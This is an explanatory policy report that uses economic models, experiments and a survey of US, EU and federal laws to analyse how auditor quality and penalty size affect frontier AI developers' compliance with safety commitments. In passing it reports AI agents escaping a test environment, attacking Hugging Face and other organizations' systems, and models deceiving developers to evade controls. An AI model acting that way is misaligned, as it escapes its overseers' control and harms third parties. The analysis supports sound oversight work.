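# How auditor quality and penalty severity affect compliance by frontier AI developers

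## Commitments, auditors and enforcers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They have promised to manage the dangers of these models, and since 2025 lawmakers in a few places have turned some of these promises into legal duties. Whether a developer keeps its commitments depends partly on its convictions and reputation, and partly on how likely someone is to discover and punish a violation and how severe the penalty would be. Auditors and enforcers largely determine that likelihood. A third-party auditor is an organization outside the developer that checks its systems or conduct against a stated standard. An enforcer is the regulator, prosecutor or court that decides whether to impose a sanction.

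### What developers have committed to do

The present commitments closely resemble a list that researchers proposed in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) said that developers should at a minimum assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but they still doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They thought government would have to provide standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply.

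Developers now typically publish a safety framework, which describes the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk, and commit to following it. They also test models before release, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in 2025, makes some of this compulsory. According to the CBS News article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to disclose their frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

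A voluntary promise has no legal force. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers, major AI companies signed a nonbinding agreement, organized by the White House, on responsible development (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The chief executives of leading companies also committed to evaluations by independent auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). A company that breaks such a promise may lose customers or provoke a stricter law, but it owes no fine for the breach itself.

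The same promise can have legal force when the company makes it to the public. Consumer-protection law forbids misleading statements, so a developer that advertises a safety measure and does not carry it out may be liable for the statement, even if it had no obligation to adopt the measure. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, partly on this argument. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to comply with its own internal policies. A second claim, that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, concerns OpenAI's conduct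 rather than its promises. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Private parties can also try consumer-protection claims. The same month, four nonprofits sued five developers under the statute that Bonta invokes, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

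A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it has promised anything, but SB 53 leaves developers to write much of the content of their own duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes this approach as one in which companies design their risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the claims. A duty to implement one's own framework is presumably only as demanding as the framework is specific. A commitment to "appropriate testing", for example, is hard to break. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026 would change this by having the state set baseline standards for every developer, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). They have no force until the legislature acts on them.

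### Who does what

Enforcement involves four actors: a government that sets the standard, a developer that keeps or breaks it, an auditor that checks compliance, and an enforcer that decides how to respond to a breach. In California, the legislature wrote SB 53, the Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors to officially recognize, the Attorney General brings cases, and a judge decides them.

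The developer knows most about its own conduct and has the most to lose by disclosing it. The enforcer can punish the developer, but it usually needs a subpoena to obtain the company's internal information and may lack the technical staff to interpret it. An auditor can supply the missing expertise and access, but it cannot punish anyone, and its access depends largely on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

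### How a violation becomes a sanction, or does not

A hypothetical case shows how these actors depend on one another. A developer's safety framework says that before every release a team will test whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. After a rival announces a launch date, the developer skips the three-week test and releases the model, reasoning that the previous version passed. The law in this example requires the developer to follow its framework, so skipping the test is a violation. Five things must happen before the developer is penalized.

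**An audit has to cover the release.** California does not require developers to undergo an audit, so there may not be one. If there is, the contract may limit it to how the model behaves, or to an earlier release. The auditor may also lack the resources to investigate thoroughly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to AI models that OpenAI supplied for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website.

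**The auditor has to find the omission.** A skipped test leaves no trace in the model, so the auditor has to look for other evidence, such as missing test logs, an approval form with an old result attached, or conflicting accounts from an engineer and her manager. An auditor who asks only for a summary of safety testing will receive the previous version's results and may mistake them for current ones. Even a diligent auditor may be unable to establish a violation if the framework defines "testing" loosely enough to include a result carried over from an earlier model.

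**The auditor has to report the omission to someone who can act.** Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote the state's law on registering AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they watch their words because they hope the companies will invite them back. METR's Rif Saurous described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, in testimony that CalMatters quoted in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the invented case, the enforcer would not learn of the omission if the auditor wrote only that documentation of pre-release testing "could be improved", or if the auditor described the omission plainly in a report that only the developer's board receives. The November recommendations would require officially licensed auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, as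 UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

**The enforcer has to open a case and prove it.** A regulator has to fit an audit report in among its other work and turn the auditor's conclusion into evidence that will persuade a judge. The developer can dispute the facts and delay handing over documents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also says the company admitted to his office more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, as Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

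**The enforcer has to impose the sanction, and it has to survive any legal challenge.** An enforcer convinced of the violation may still accept a promise to do better, particularly if the model has done no visible harm. A court may also read the framework more favorably to the developer than the enforcer did.

The losses compound. Give each step a probability, on condition that the case has got that far, and the chance that the violation ends in a sanction is the product of all five:

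qV = P(audit covers it) × P(auditor finds it) × P(auditor reports it) × P(enforcer brings a case) × P(sanction stands)

Here qV is the probability of a sanction if the developer violates. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, none of them very low, the product is about 0.11, so roughly one violation in nine would be punished. An auditor who never missed an omission would raise qV to 0.14. One who also reported every omission would raise it to 0.20, and the other four-fifths of violations would still go unpunished for reasons outside the auditor's control. The actual values for AI developers are unknown. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because an enforcer will probably act more readily on a report from an auditor whose past findings have proved correct.

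The formula leaves out cases that reach the enforcer without an auditor, such as when an employee comes forward or a victim complains. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, and Bonta's suit grew out of that attack, not an audit finding. But a skipped test has no victim unless the model later does harm, and perhaps only a few employees know of it. An auditor may be the only outsider with a realistic chance of noticing such a violation.

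A developer that complied can also be sanctioned through the same chain of steps. Suppose the team did run the test but filed the results under the model's internal code name, and the auditor recorded the test as missing. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct such factual errors before an auditor concludes. If the error survives that and the later steps, the developer is sanctioned despite having complied. The probability of this outcome is written qC. The higher it is, the less a developer gains by complying, because compliance offers less protection from sanctions.

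### Evaluation, audit and certification

Evaluations and audits are different, though news reports often use the terms interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as measuring or analyzing the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give outsiders assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. Audits often include evaluations of models, but Brundage and colleagues argue that these are not sufficient by themselves, because risk also arises from a company's computing hardware and from how it makes decisions, including decisions about models that it uses only internally.

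Suppose a developer skips a biological-weapons test that its framework requires. An outside laboratory evaluating the released model might run the test itself and find the model harmless. That result would be useful, but it would not show whether the developer had run the test. An audit of the developer's conduct could find the violation even though the model was harmless. A developer could also follow every line of its framework and still release a dangerous model because the framework required the wrong tests.

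Certification is a decision that a model or company meets a standard, usually with some benefit attached. That benefit can be substantial, as in an earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), whose history CalMatters records in *SB 813* (2026). That version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped the scheme. Under the law that Newsom signed in September 2026, the fact that an audit took place is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it.

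The final law creates the independent verification organization, or IVO. The term covers private auditors that a government has licensed or designated to verify AI developers. In California, an IVO will be an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has recognized for its expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for those assessments, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest and misrepresentations in its audit reports. The designation is recognition of the auditor's expertise, not a state endorsement of any model the auditor has examined. Developers can still hire an IVO, another auditor or no auditor.

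Under a companion law that sets a lower tier, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law will have to register with the state starting in 2029, according to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, and no auditor can hold that title in California until it does.

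### Better auditors, larger penalties

The two changes to this system that attract the most attention are better auditors and larger penalties. Better auditors find more real violations, report what they find and accuse fewer compliant developers, but whether this changes a developer's behaviour depends on what the enforcer does with their reports. A larger penalty directly changes the developer's calculation of whether to comply. It also gives the developer more reason to hide a skipped test and the auditor more reason to soften its report on a client, and the enforcer may want stronger proof before it acts. The effect of each change, alone or combined with the other, therefore depends on how all the actors respond.

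Direct evidence on how auditors and penalties affect frontier developers' compliance is scarce. The nonprofits' complaint against "the Frontier AI Companies" names only five. That is too few for a statistical comparison of developers under strict and lax enforcement. The laws are also new. SB 53 is little more than a year old, and the similar measures it inspired in New York and Illinois are younger still. Sanctions are few, and Reuters reports in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that Bonta's case is the first any state has brought over the 2026 cyberattacks. Most conclusions about auditors and penalties therefore have to come from formal models, laboratory experiments and sectors with a longer history of regulation, and they apply to AI developers only to the extent that their situation is similar.

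Waiting for more cases will be of limited help, because the record contains only the violations that somebody discovered or admitted. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If the number of known violations rises next year, developers could be behaving worse or auditors could be getting better, and nobody could tell which from the count alone.

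## How a developer weighs compliance against the expected penalty

In the simplest account, a developer weighs the gain from skipping a required test, such as launching three weeks earlier, against the risk of punishment. A developer that cared only about money would multiply the penalty by the probability of incurring it, and skip the test if the gain was larger. Real developers also act on conviction and worry about their reputation, and few are likely to do this calculation explicitly. The account is still useful because it shows how large a penalty must be to deter a developer when those other motives fail, and how that size depends on the auditor's quality. The evidence for it comes from formal models and laboratory experiments, not from observing AI companies.

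### Probability times severity

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The cost of an offense depends on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, multiplies the two, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters them as much as a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 fine.

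However, raising the probability of conviction costs the government more than raising the fine, because it requires more police, judges and investigators, while a fine only transfers money. Becker concluded that if offenders were risk-neutral, a government could keep lowering the probability and raising the fine in proportion. Deterrence would stay the same and enforcement would get cheaper, until the government caught very few offenders and fined them enormously. He acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high.

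The same reasoning is appealing for AI because few people can audit a frontier developer, while a legislature can raise a maximum fine tenfold by amending one line of a law.

*Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) calculates the optimal fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection, plus what it costs the state to impose the fine. Suppose that a polluter causes $10,000 of harm, that the state detects half of all polluters, and that imposing a fine costs $3,000. The optimal fine is $10,000 ÷ 0.5 + $3,000, or $23,000. The polluter then pays $11,500 on average, which equals the harm plus the $1,500 that the state can expect to spend on imposing the fine. The formula leaves out the cost of inspections because the state pays it whether or not this polluter pollutes. That cost affects the fine only indirectly, through the rate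 of detection that the state chooses to pay for.

This fine is meant to make offenders pay for the harm they do, not to make everyone comply. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a polluter whose benefit exceeds the expected fine goes ahead, and society is better off. A legislature that requires every developer to test for biological-weapons risk has presumably decided that none should be able to skip the test by paying a fine, so it needs a penalty that outweighs the developer's gain from skipping. Harm would also be a difficult basis for the fine, because a skipped test usually does no harm but might, very rarely, contribute to a catastrophe.

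### The condition for complying

Let G be the developer's gain from violating and F the severity of the penalty, both in dollars. The developer faces a sanction with probability qV if it violates and qC if it complies. A violation is then worth G − qV × F on average. Compliance is worth −qC × F, because even a compliant developer may suffer a wrongful sanction. The developer complies if compliance is worth at least as much:

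−qC × F ≥ G − qV × F

Moving the penalty terms to one side gives the compliance condition:

(qV − qC) × F ≥ G

A penalty therefore deters only to the extent that violators are more likely to be penalized than compliant developers. Dividing G by the difference between the two probabilities, qV − qC, gives the smallest penalty that makes a risk-neutral developer comply. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derive the same condition for criminal courts, where 1 − qV is the chance of acquitting a guilty person and qC is the chance of convicting an innocent one. According to them, a 1986 model by Png implies that the two errors weaken deterrence equally. Acquitting the guilty raises the expected return from crime, and convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying the law.

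Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from a violation. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter the violation under each of three auditors, using invented probabilities. The last column shows that penalty if the auditor never caused a wrongful sanction.

| Auditor | qV | qC | Gap | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if qC were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | $128 million | $125 million |
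| Middling | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | $222 million | $200 million |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | $1 billion | $500 million |

The poor auditor leads to a sanction for one violation in five, a quarter of the good auditor's rate, but the penalty needed to deter violations is almost eight times as large. Without wrongful sanctions, that penalty would be half of the $1 billion now needed under the poor auditor. Wrongful sanctions have a larger effect when a developer's chance of being sanctioned is already similar whether it complies or not. If qC, the chance that a compliant developer is sanctioned, rose by one percentage point, the penalty needed would rise by less than $2 million under the good auditor and by about $111 million under the poor one.

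When qV and qC are equal, no penalty is large enough to make a developer comply, because complying doesn't reduce its chance of being penalized. If qC were higher than qV, a larger penalty would encourage violations. This could happen if an auditor judged developers mainly by the flaws in their paperwork. A developer that ran every test would submit hundreds of pages in which the auditor could find faults, while one that skipped the tests might submit a two-page summary with none.

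An increase in wrongful sanctions does not always narrow the gap. Rizzolli and Stanca report Lando's 2006 argument that convicting the wrong person for a crime that did take place does not weaken deterrence, roughly because someone who commits a crime of their own is as exposed to such a mistake as someone who does not, so it raises both probabilities equally. This argument seems to have little relevance to AI audits. An auditor is unlikely to confuse one developer with another, but may well report a violation that never happened, as with the misfiled test. A developer exposes itself to this second kind of mistake by complying with the rule.

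The condition also distinguishes two reforms that people might both call stricter standards. Rizzolli and Stanca note that requiring more evidence to convict leads to fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals, while better forensic technology reduces both errors. An enforcer that requires stronger proof therefore lowers both qC and qV, and the gap between them may widen or narrow. An auditor that gets better at telling a skipped test from a misfiled one raises qV and lowers qC, which widens the gap.

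### Wrongful fines in the laboratory

Rizzolli and Stanca tested whether wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence in experiments with 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. They set the error rates themselves, which avoids the problem with court records, where nobody knows how many convictions are wrongful. Each student started with a known sum and chose whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Students knew the chance of a €10 fine if they stole and the chance of the same fine if they did not. Those who stole kept the money even if they were fined.

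In the first study, 48 students each made the choice under several combinations of these chances. With €10 to start with, they chose as follows:

| Chance of a fine after stealing | Chance of a fine after not stealing | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 86.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 77.1% |

The gap is 0.5 in each of the last three rows, so the €10 fine reduced the expected gain from stealing from €10 to €5. The compliance condition predicts more theft in these rows than in the first, and theft rose sharply in all three. In the third row, which is the most relevant to audits, every thief paid the fine, but theft was still almost three times as common as in the first row because half of the honest students would have paid it too.

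The condition predicted the level of theft less accurately. It implies that every student would steal in the last three rows of the table, but between 13 and 23 percent refused. Some people evidently follow a rule even when they would gain by breaking it.

In the second study, 144 other students each chose once whether to steal. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 75.0 percent of students stole, compared with 91.7 percent when half of the honest students had to pay it. Wrongful fines therefore weakened deterrence more than missed ones, although the expected gain from stealing was €5 in both cases. In the first study, the same difference was small and only marginally significant.

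Risk aversion would explain the difference. A risk-averse person minds losing €10 more when they have less money. An honest student with €10 who pays a wrongful fine ends with nothing, whereas a thief who is fined still has €10. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this explanation by changing the starting sums. When students who risked wrongful fines started with €20, 77.8 percent stole. When students whose thefts might go unpunished started with nothing, 94.4 percent stole. After accounting for risk aversion, the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of wrongful fines and unpunished thefts, and so no sign that the injustice of a wrongful fine had a separate effect.

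*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) also argues from theory that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, and uses this to justify the different standards of proof in criminal and civil law. California's suit against OpenAI is a civil case, which generally requires less proof than a criminal case does.

The experiment is good evidence that wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence, but it can't show how much they would weaken it among AI developers. The students risked €10, knew the exact probabilities, decided alone and had no reputation at stake. A developer could risk $100 million, has to guess at qV and qC, and decides through many people with different interests.

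### One weak link

Treating the enforcer's two steps as one makes qV the product of four probabilities (coverage, detection, reporting and sanction), so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If audits cover one release in four, qV is at most 0.25, however good the auditor is.

Suppose the auditor in this case detects 95 percent of the violations it has a chance to see and reports 95 percent of those, and the enforcer sanctions 90 percent of those reported. Then qV is 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.20, no higher than with the poor auditor in the table. Even with no wrongful sanctions, the developer that stands to gain $100 million would comply only if the penalty were at least $492 million. A flawless auditor would lower this threshold to $444 million, while auditing half of all releases with the same auditor as before would lower it to $246 million.

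A 10 percent improvement in any of the four links raises qV by 10 percent. The weakest link deserves attention because it has the most room to improve. Coverage of 0.25 could quadruple, whereas detection of 0.95 can rise by only about 5 percent. The qV of 0.80 in the "good auditor" row would require all four links to be around 0.95, including coverage and the enforcer's response, which are largely outside the auditor's control.

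Polinsky and Shavell similarly extend their fine to cases in which prosecution may fail after detection. If the state detected half of all polluters and fined only half of those, the fine for $10,000 of harm would rise from $23,000 to $43,000, before adding anything for investigation costs.

Doubling the number of audits without improving them would double both qV and qC. Under the poor auditor, qV would rise to 0.40 and qC to 0.20. The penalty needed would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, but one compliant developer in five would be sanctioned. Of these improvements, only reducing the auditor's false accusations both widens the gap and protects compliant developers.

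### What the formula leaves out

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from Steven Shavell. A developer with $600 million in assets can lose at most $600 million, however large the fine. Under the poor auditor, the largest possible fine would offset only 0.10 × $600 million, or $60 million, of its $100 million gain. No fine would make this developer comply unless the gap widened from 0.10 to at least 0.17.

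In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this limit takes effect once the harm passes a threshold. The state can set the fine that the formula recommends for harm below the threshold, but beyond it the best the state can do is take everything the offender has, and too many people still offend. A legal maximum on fines has the same effect as a shortage of assets, and for a company as rich as Google it may apply at a much lower level of harm. Either limit weakens Becker's case for rare but enormous fines, because the rarer the fine, the larger it has to be. The remaining option is to raise the probability of a deserved sanction relative to a wrongful one, which depends heavily on the auditor.

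A government can also charge developers in advance instead of fining them after a violation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) proposes that AI providers pay a fee to enter the market and then choose from a set of licenses, each of which pays out market revenue according to how the model performs on tests. The regulator designs the licenses so that a provider whose model falls short of the standard cannot expect to recover its fee from any of them, while a provider whose model meets the standard can expect a profit from at least one. Non-compliant providers therefore choose to stay out. Because providers pay in advance, they cannot avoid the penalty by having too little money later.

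The design works only if no blend of two non-compliant models would count as compliant, since a provider could otherwise pass by mixing them. It also evaluates models by their outputs alone. This suits rules about accuracy or fairness, which Singh and colleagues used to test the design, but like any evaluation of a model, it would not reveal that a provider had skipped a test.

**Competition can increase what a developer gains by skipping a test.** Singh and colleagues observe that providers often evade regulation to lower development costs. For a frontier developer, the delay may cost far more than the test itself. Suppose that a three-week test costs $2 million and each week's delay costs $30 million in lost business. The developer gains $92 million by skipping the test. If a rival then announces a launch date and the cost of each week's delay rises to $100 million, the gain rises to $302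 million. The penalty needed to deter skipping the test rises from $118 million to $387 million under the good auditor, and from $920 million to just over $3 billion under the poor one.

A fine that was adequate when the legislature chose it could therefore fail to deter a developer during a race, when the temptation to cut a test short is greatest. The enforcer may not notice that the fine has become too small. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can observe the harm from an offense but not the offender's benefit, and a developer has no reason to disclose what a week's lead is worth to it. The developer also gains immediately, while a lawsuit may take years. If it discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $128 million fine five years from now is equivalent to a fine of about $79 million today.

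**Managers who decide whether to comply may not pay the company's fine.** Shareholders bear that fine, while the manager who decides whether to cancel the test faces her own gain and penalty. Suppose she will receive a $500,000 bonus if the model launches on time and lose $1 million in future pay if the company is sanctioned. Under the good auditor, the gap of 0.78 makes her expected loss from skipping the test $780,000, so she runs it. Under the middling auditor, the expected loss is $450,000, so she skips the test, even if the company's fine is high enough to make compliance better for shareholders. Raising that fine would not change her decision unless the board passed some of it on to her, for instance by withholding pay.

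**Developers may not be risk-neutral.** Becker discussed the common belief among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this holds only for people who like risk. People who dislike risk respond more to severity, because a small chance of a ruinous fine worries them more than its average cost would suggest. The studies he cited, of seven types of felony in the United States, usually found that the probability of punishment had the larger effect. He took this to suggest that felons, on balance, like risk. It is unclear whether frontier developers do. A developer betting its future on being first might accept risks that an established company with other profitable businesses would refuse.

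Risk aversion can make a developer comply at a lower penalty, but it can also lead it to violate when the penalty is very large and auditors sometimes fine compliant developers. Take a developer worth $1 billion that minds each further dollar of loss more as it gets poorer (its utility is the logarithm of its wealth). Under the poor auditor, a penalty of about $780 million makes it comply, whereas a risk-neutral developer would require $1 billion. Above about $955 million, however, it goes back to violating. A wrongful fine of that size would leave a compliant developer with almost nothing, while a violator would have $100 million more left after the same fine. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but wrongful fines were so damaging in the student experiment for the same reason.

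**The probabilities respond to the penalty.** Polinsky and Shavell point out that people will do more to avoid detection when the fine is larger, but the formula treats qV as fixed while F rises. Suppose that the penalty under the middling auditor doubles from $222 million to $444 million, and that the developer puts so much more effort into concealing violations that qV falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The gap shrinks to 0.20, and the larger penalty offsets only $89 million of the $100 million gain, so a developer that complied before the increase now violates. The effect would be similar if enforcers imposed harsh penalties less often. Whether concealment ever reduces qV this much is an empirical question that Polinsky and Shavell's model does not settle. They conclude only that the best fine could be higher or lower once the state takes concealment into account.

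### Penalty saturation

The compliance condition describes a yes-or-no choice. Once the penalty is large enough, the developer complies fully, and raising it further has no effect. Many real commitments allow partial compliance, since a developer can test for a day, a week or a month. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a choice of this kind and finds that fines have diminishing returns, known in the paper as the penalty saturation effect.

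One study of this trade-off concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model. Privacy laws in the European Union and China give people a right to have their data deleted, but erasing a stored file does not undo what the model learned from it. In the study, a company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and an auditor chooses how many tests to run, at a fixed cost per test. More thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, and the loss grows steeply near complete removal. If the company fails any test, it pays a fine and has to unlearn the data to a minimum standard.

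Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given number of tests, a higher fine always leads to more thorough unlearning, but each further increase has less effect. This is because the company first makes the improvements that reduce accuracy least, and later ones reduce it more and more. They found the same pattern when they simulated the auditor and the company responding to each other. Compliance improved sharply as the fine rose from a very low level, and began to level off once the fine was about twice the cost of a single test.

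Compliance never gets worse as the fine rises, so saturation is a weaker result than its name may suggest. Lin and colleagues add that excessive penalties can be counterproductive because they impose social costs without a proportional improvement in compliance. A larger fine could therefore deter more and still not be worth its social costs.

The result also depends on assumptions that suit frontier AI imperfectly:

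- An outside authority fixes the fine, and the company always pays it after failing a test. The auditor and the enforcer are in effect one body, which never hesitates to punish and counts the revenue from fines as a benefit.
- Both sides know how much accuracy unlearning costs the company. A frontier auditor rarely knows what a week's delay is worth to the developer.
- The tests are independent of one another, so running more of them always helps. Real tests of the same model may share a blind spot, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.
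- In the main analysis, a company that unlearns completely never pays a fine. Wrongful sanctions, which doubled the penalty needed under the poor auditor, are absent.

The simulations take their figures from a model with 7,850 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 images, so the point at which the effect of fines levels off can't be used to set the right fine for a frontier developer. The reason it levels off may still apply, because a frontier developer is also likely to make its cheapest safety improvements first.

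In the model's compliance condition, the probability of detection rises with the size of the violation, because a company that barely unlearns leaves more for a test to find. A frontier developer in a similar position would have little reason to skip a whole test if it could shorten one instead. Cutting a three-week test to two weeks would save less time than skipping it, but an auditor would find the cut harder to detect and to describe as a violation.

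## The penalties developers face and their record of compliance

With the good auditor in the earlier example, deterring a violation worth $100 million took a penalty of $128 million. No American state can fine a frontier developer nearly that much for a single violation. California's maximum is $1 million, and New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations once their laws take effect. The European Union's maximum for the largest developers is more than $1 billion, and a bill in Congress would fine developers up to $1 million for each day a violation lasts. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalty.

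### Duties and maximum penalties

| Law, bill or agreement | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Follow the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models; supply information on request; give access for evaluations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about either risk or compliance | $1 million per violation | In force |
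| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Similar to the states' | $1 million per day | Discussion draft |
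| FRONTIER Act | Similar to the states', plus an annual audit and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by an IVO | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July 2026; sponsors are rewriting it |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

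The three state laws are very similar. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four grounds for a fine: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four. Illinois adds a fifth, failing to have the annual audit, which neither other state requires, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

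In all three states the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so $1 million is a maximum. None of the clauses specifies how to count violations. If a developer skipped the same test before five releases, a California court could impose up to $1 million if it counted one violation, or up to $5 million if it counted five.

Developers must report only a narrow set of incidents. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception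 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody may therefore fall outside the duty to report. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

Lawmakers also reduced the fines before the laws took effect. The maximum in SB 53 had been $10 million, according to the same analysis. In New York, the version signed in December 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026). It also let the attorney general seek court orders. The governor had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current clause sets fines a tenth as large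 and does not provide for court orders. SB 53 also lost a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030, which appears in an earlier version preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

In Illinois, a developer that skips its audit faces a maximum fine of $1 million, the same as one that breaks its framework. A developer with a serious violation to hide might prefer the fine to an audit report that it would have to publish in redacted form and send to the attorney general. But skipping the audit would look suspicious, and the maximum fine for doing so again is $3 million.

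The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a request for documents, supplying incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the underlying rules. California's penalty clause has no equivalent. A developer that responded to the Commission as Bonta alleges OpenAI responded to his subpoenas could be fined up to 3 percent of turnover for that alone.

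To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also disclose its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it decides. Any fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account commitments the developer has made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals risks paying more.

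### The federal proposals and the White House accord

The $1 million-a-day figure appears in two related federal texts. The first is the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft whose frontier-model provisions carry penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The second is the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that six House members introduced in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as part of the wider Great American AI Act framework. Both texts provide for licensed IVOs. The draft made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, responsible for licensing, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, while the bill gives that responsibility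 to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

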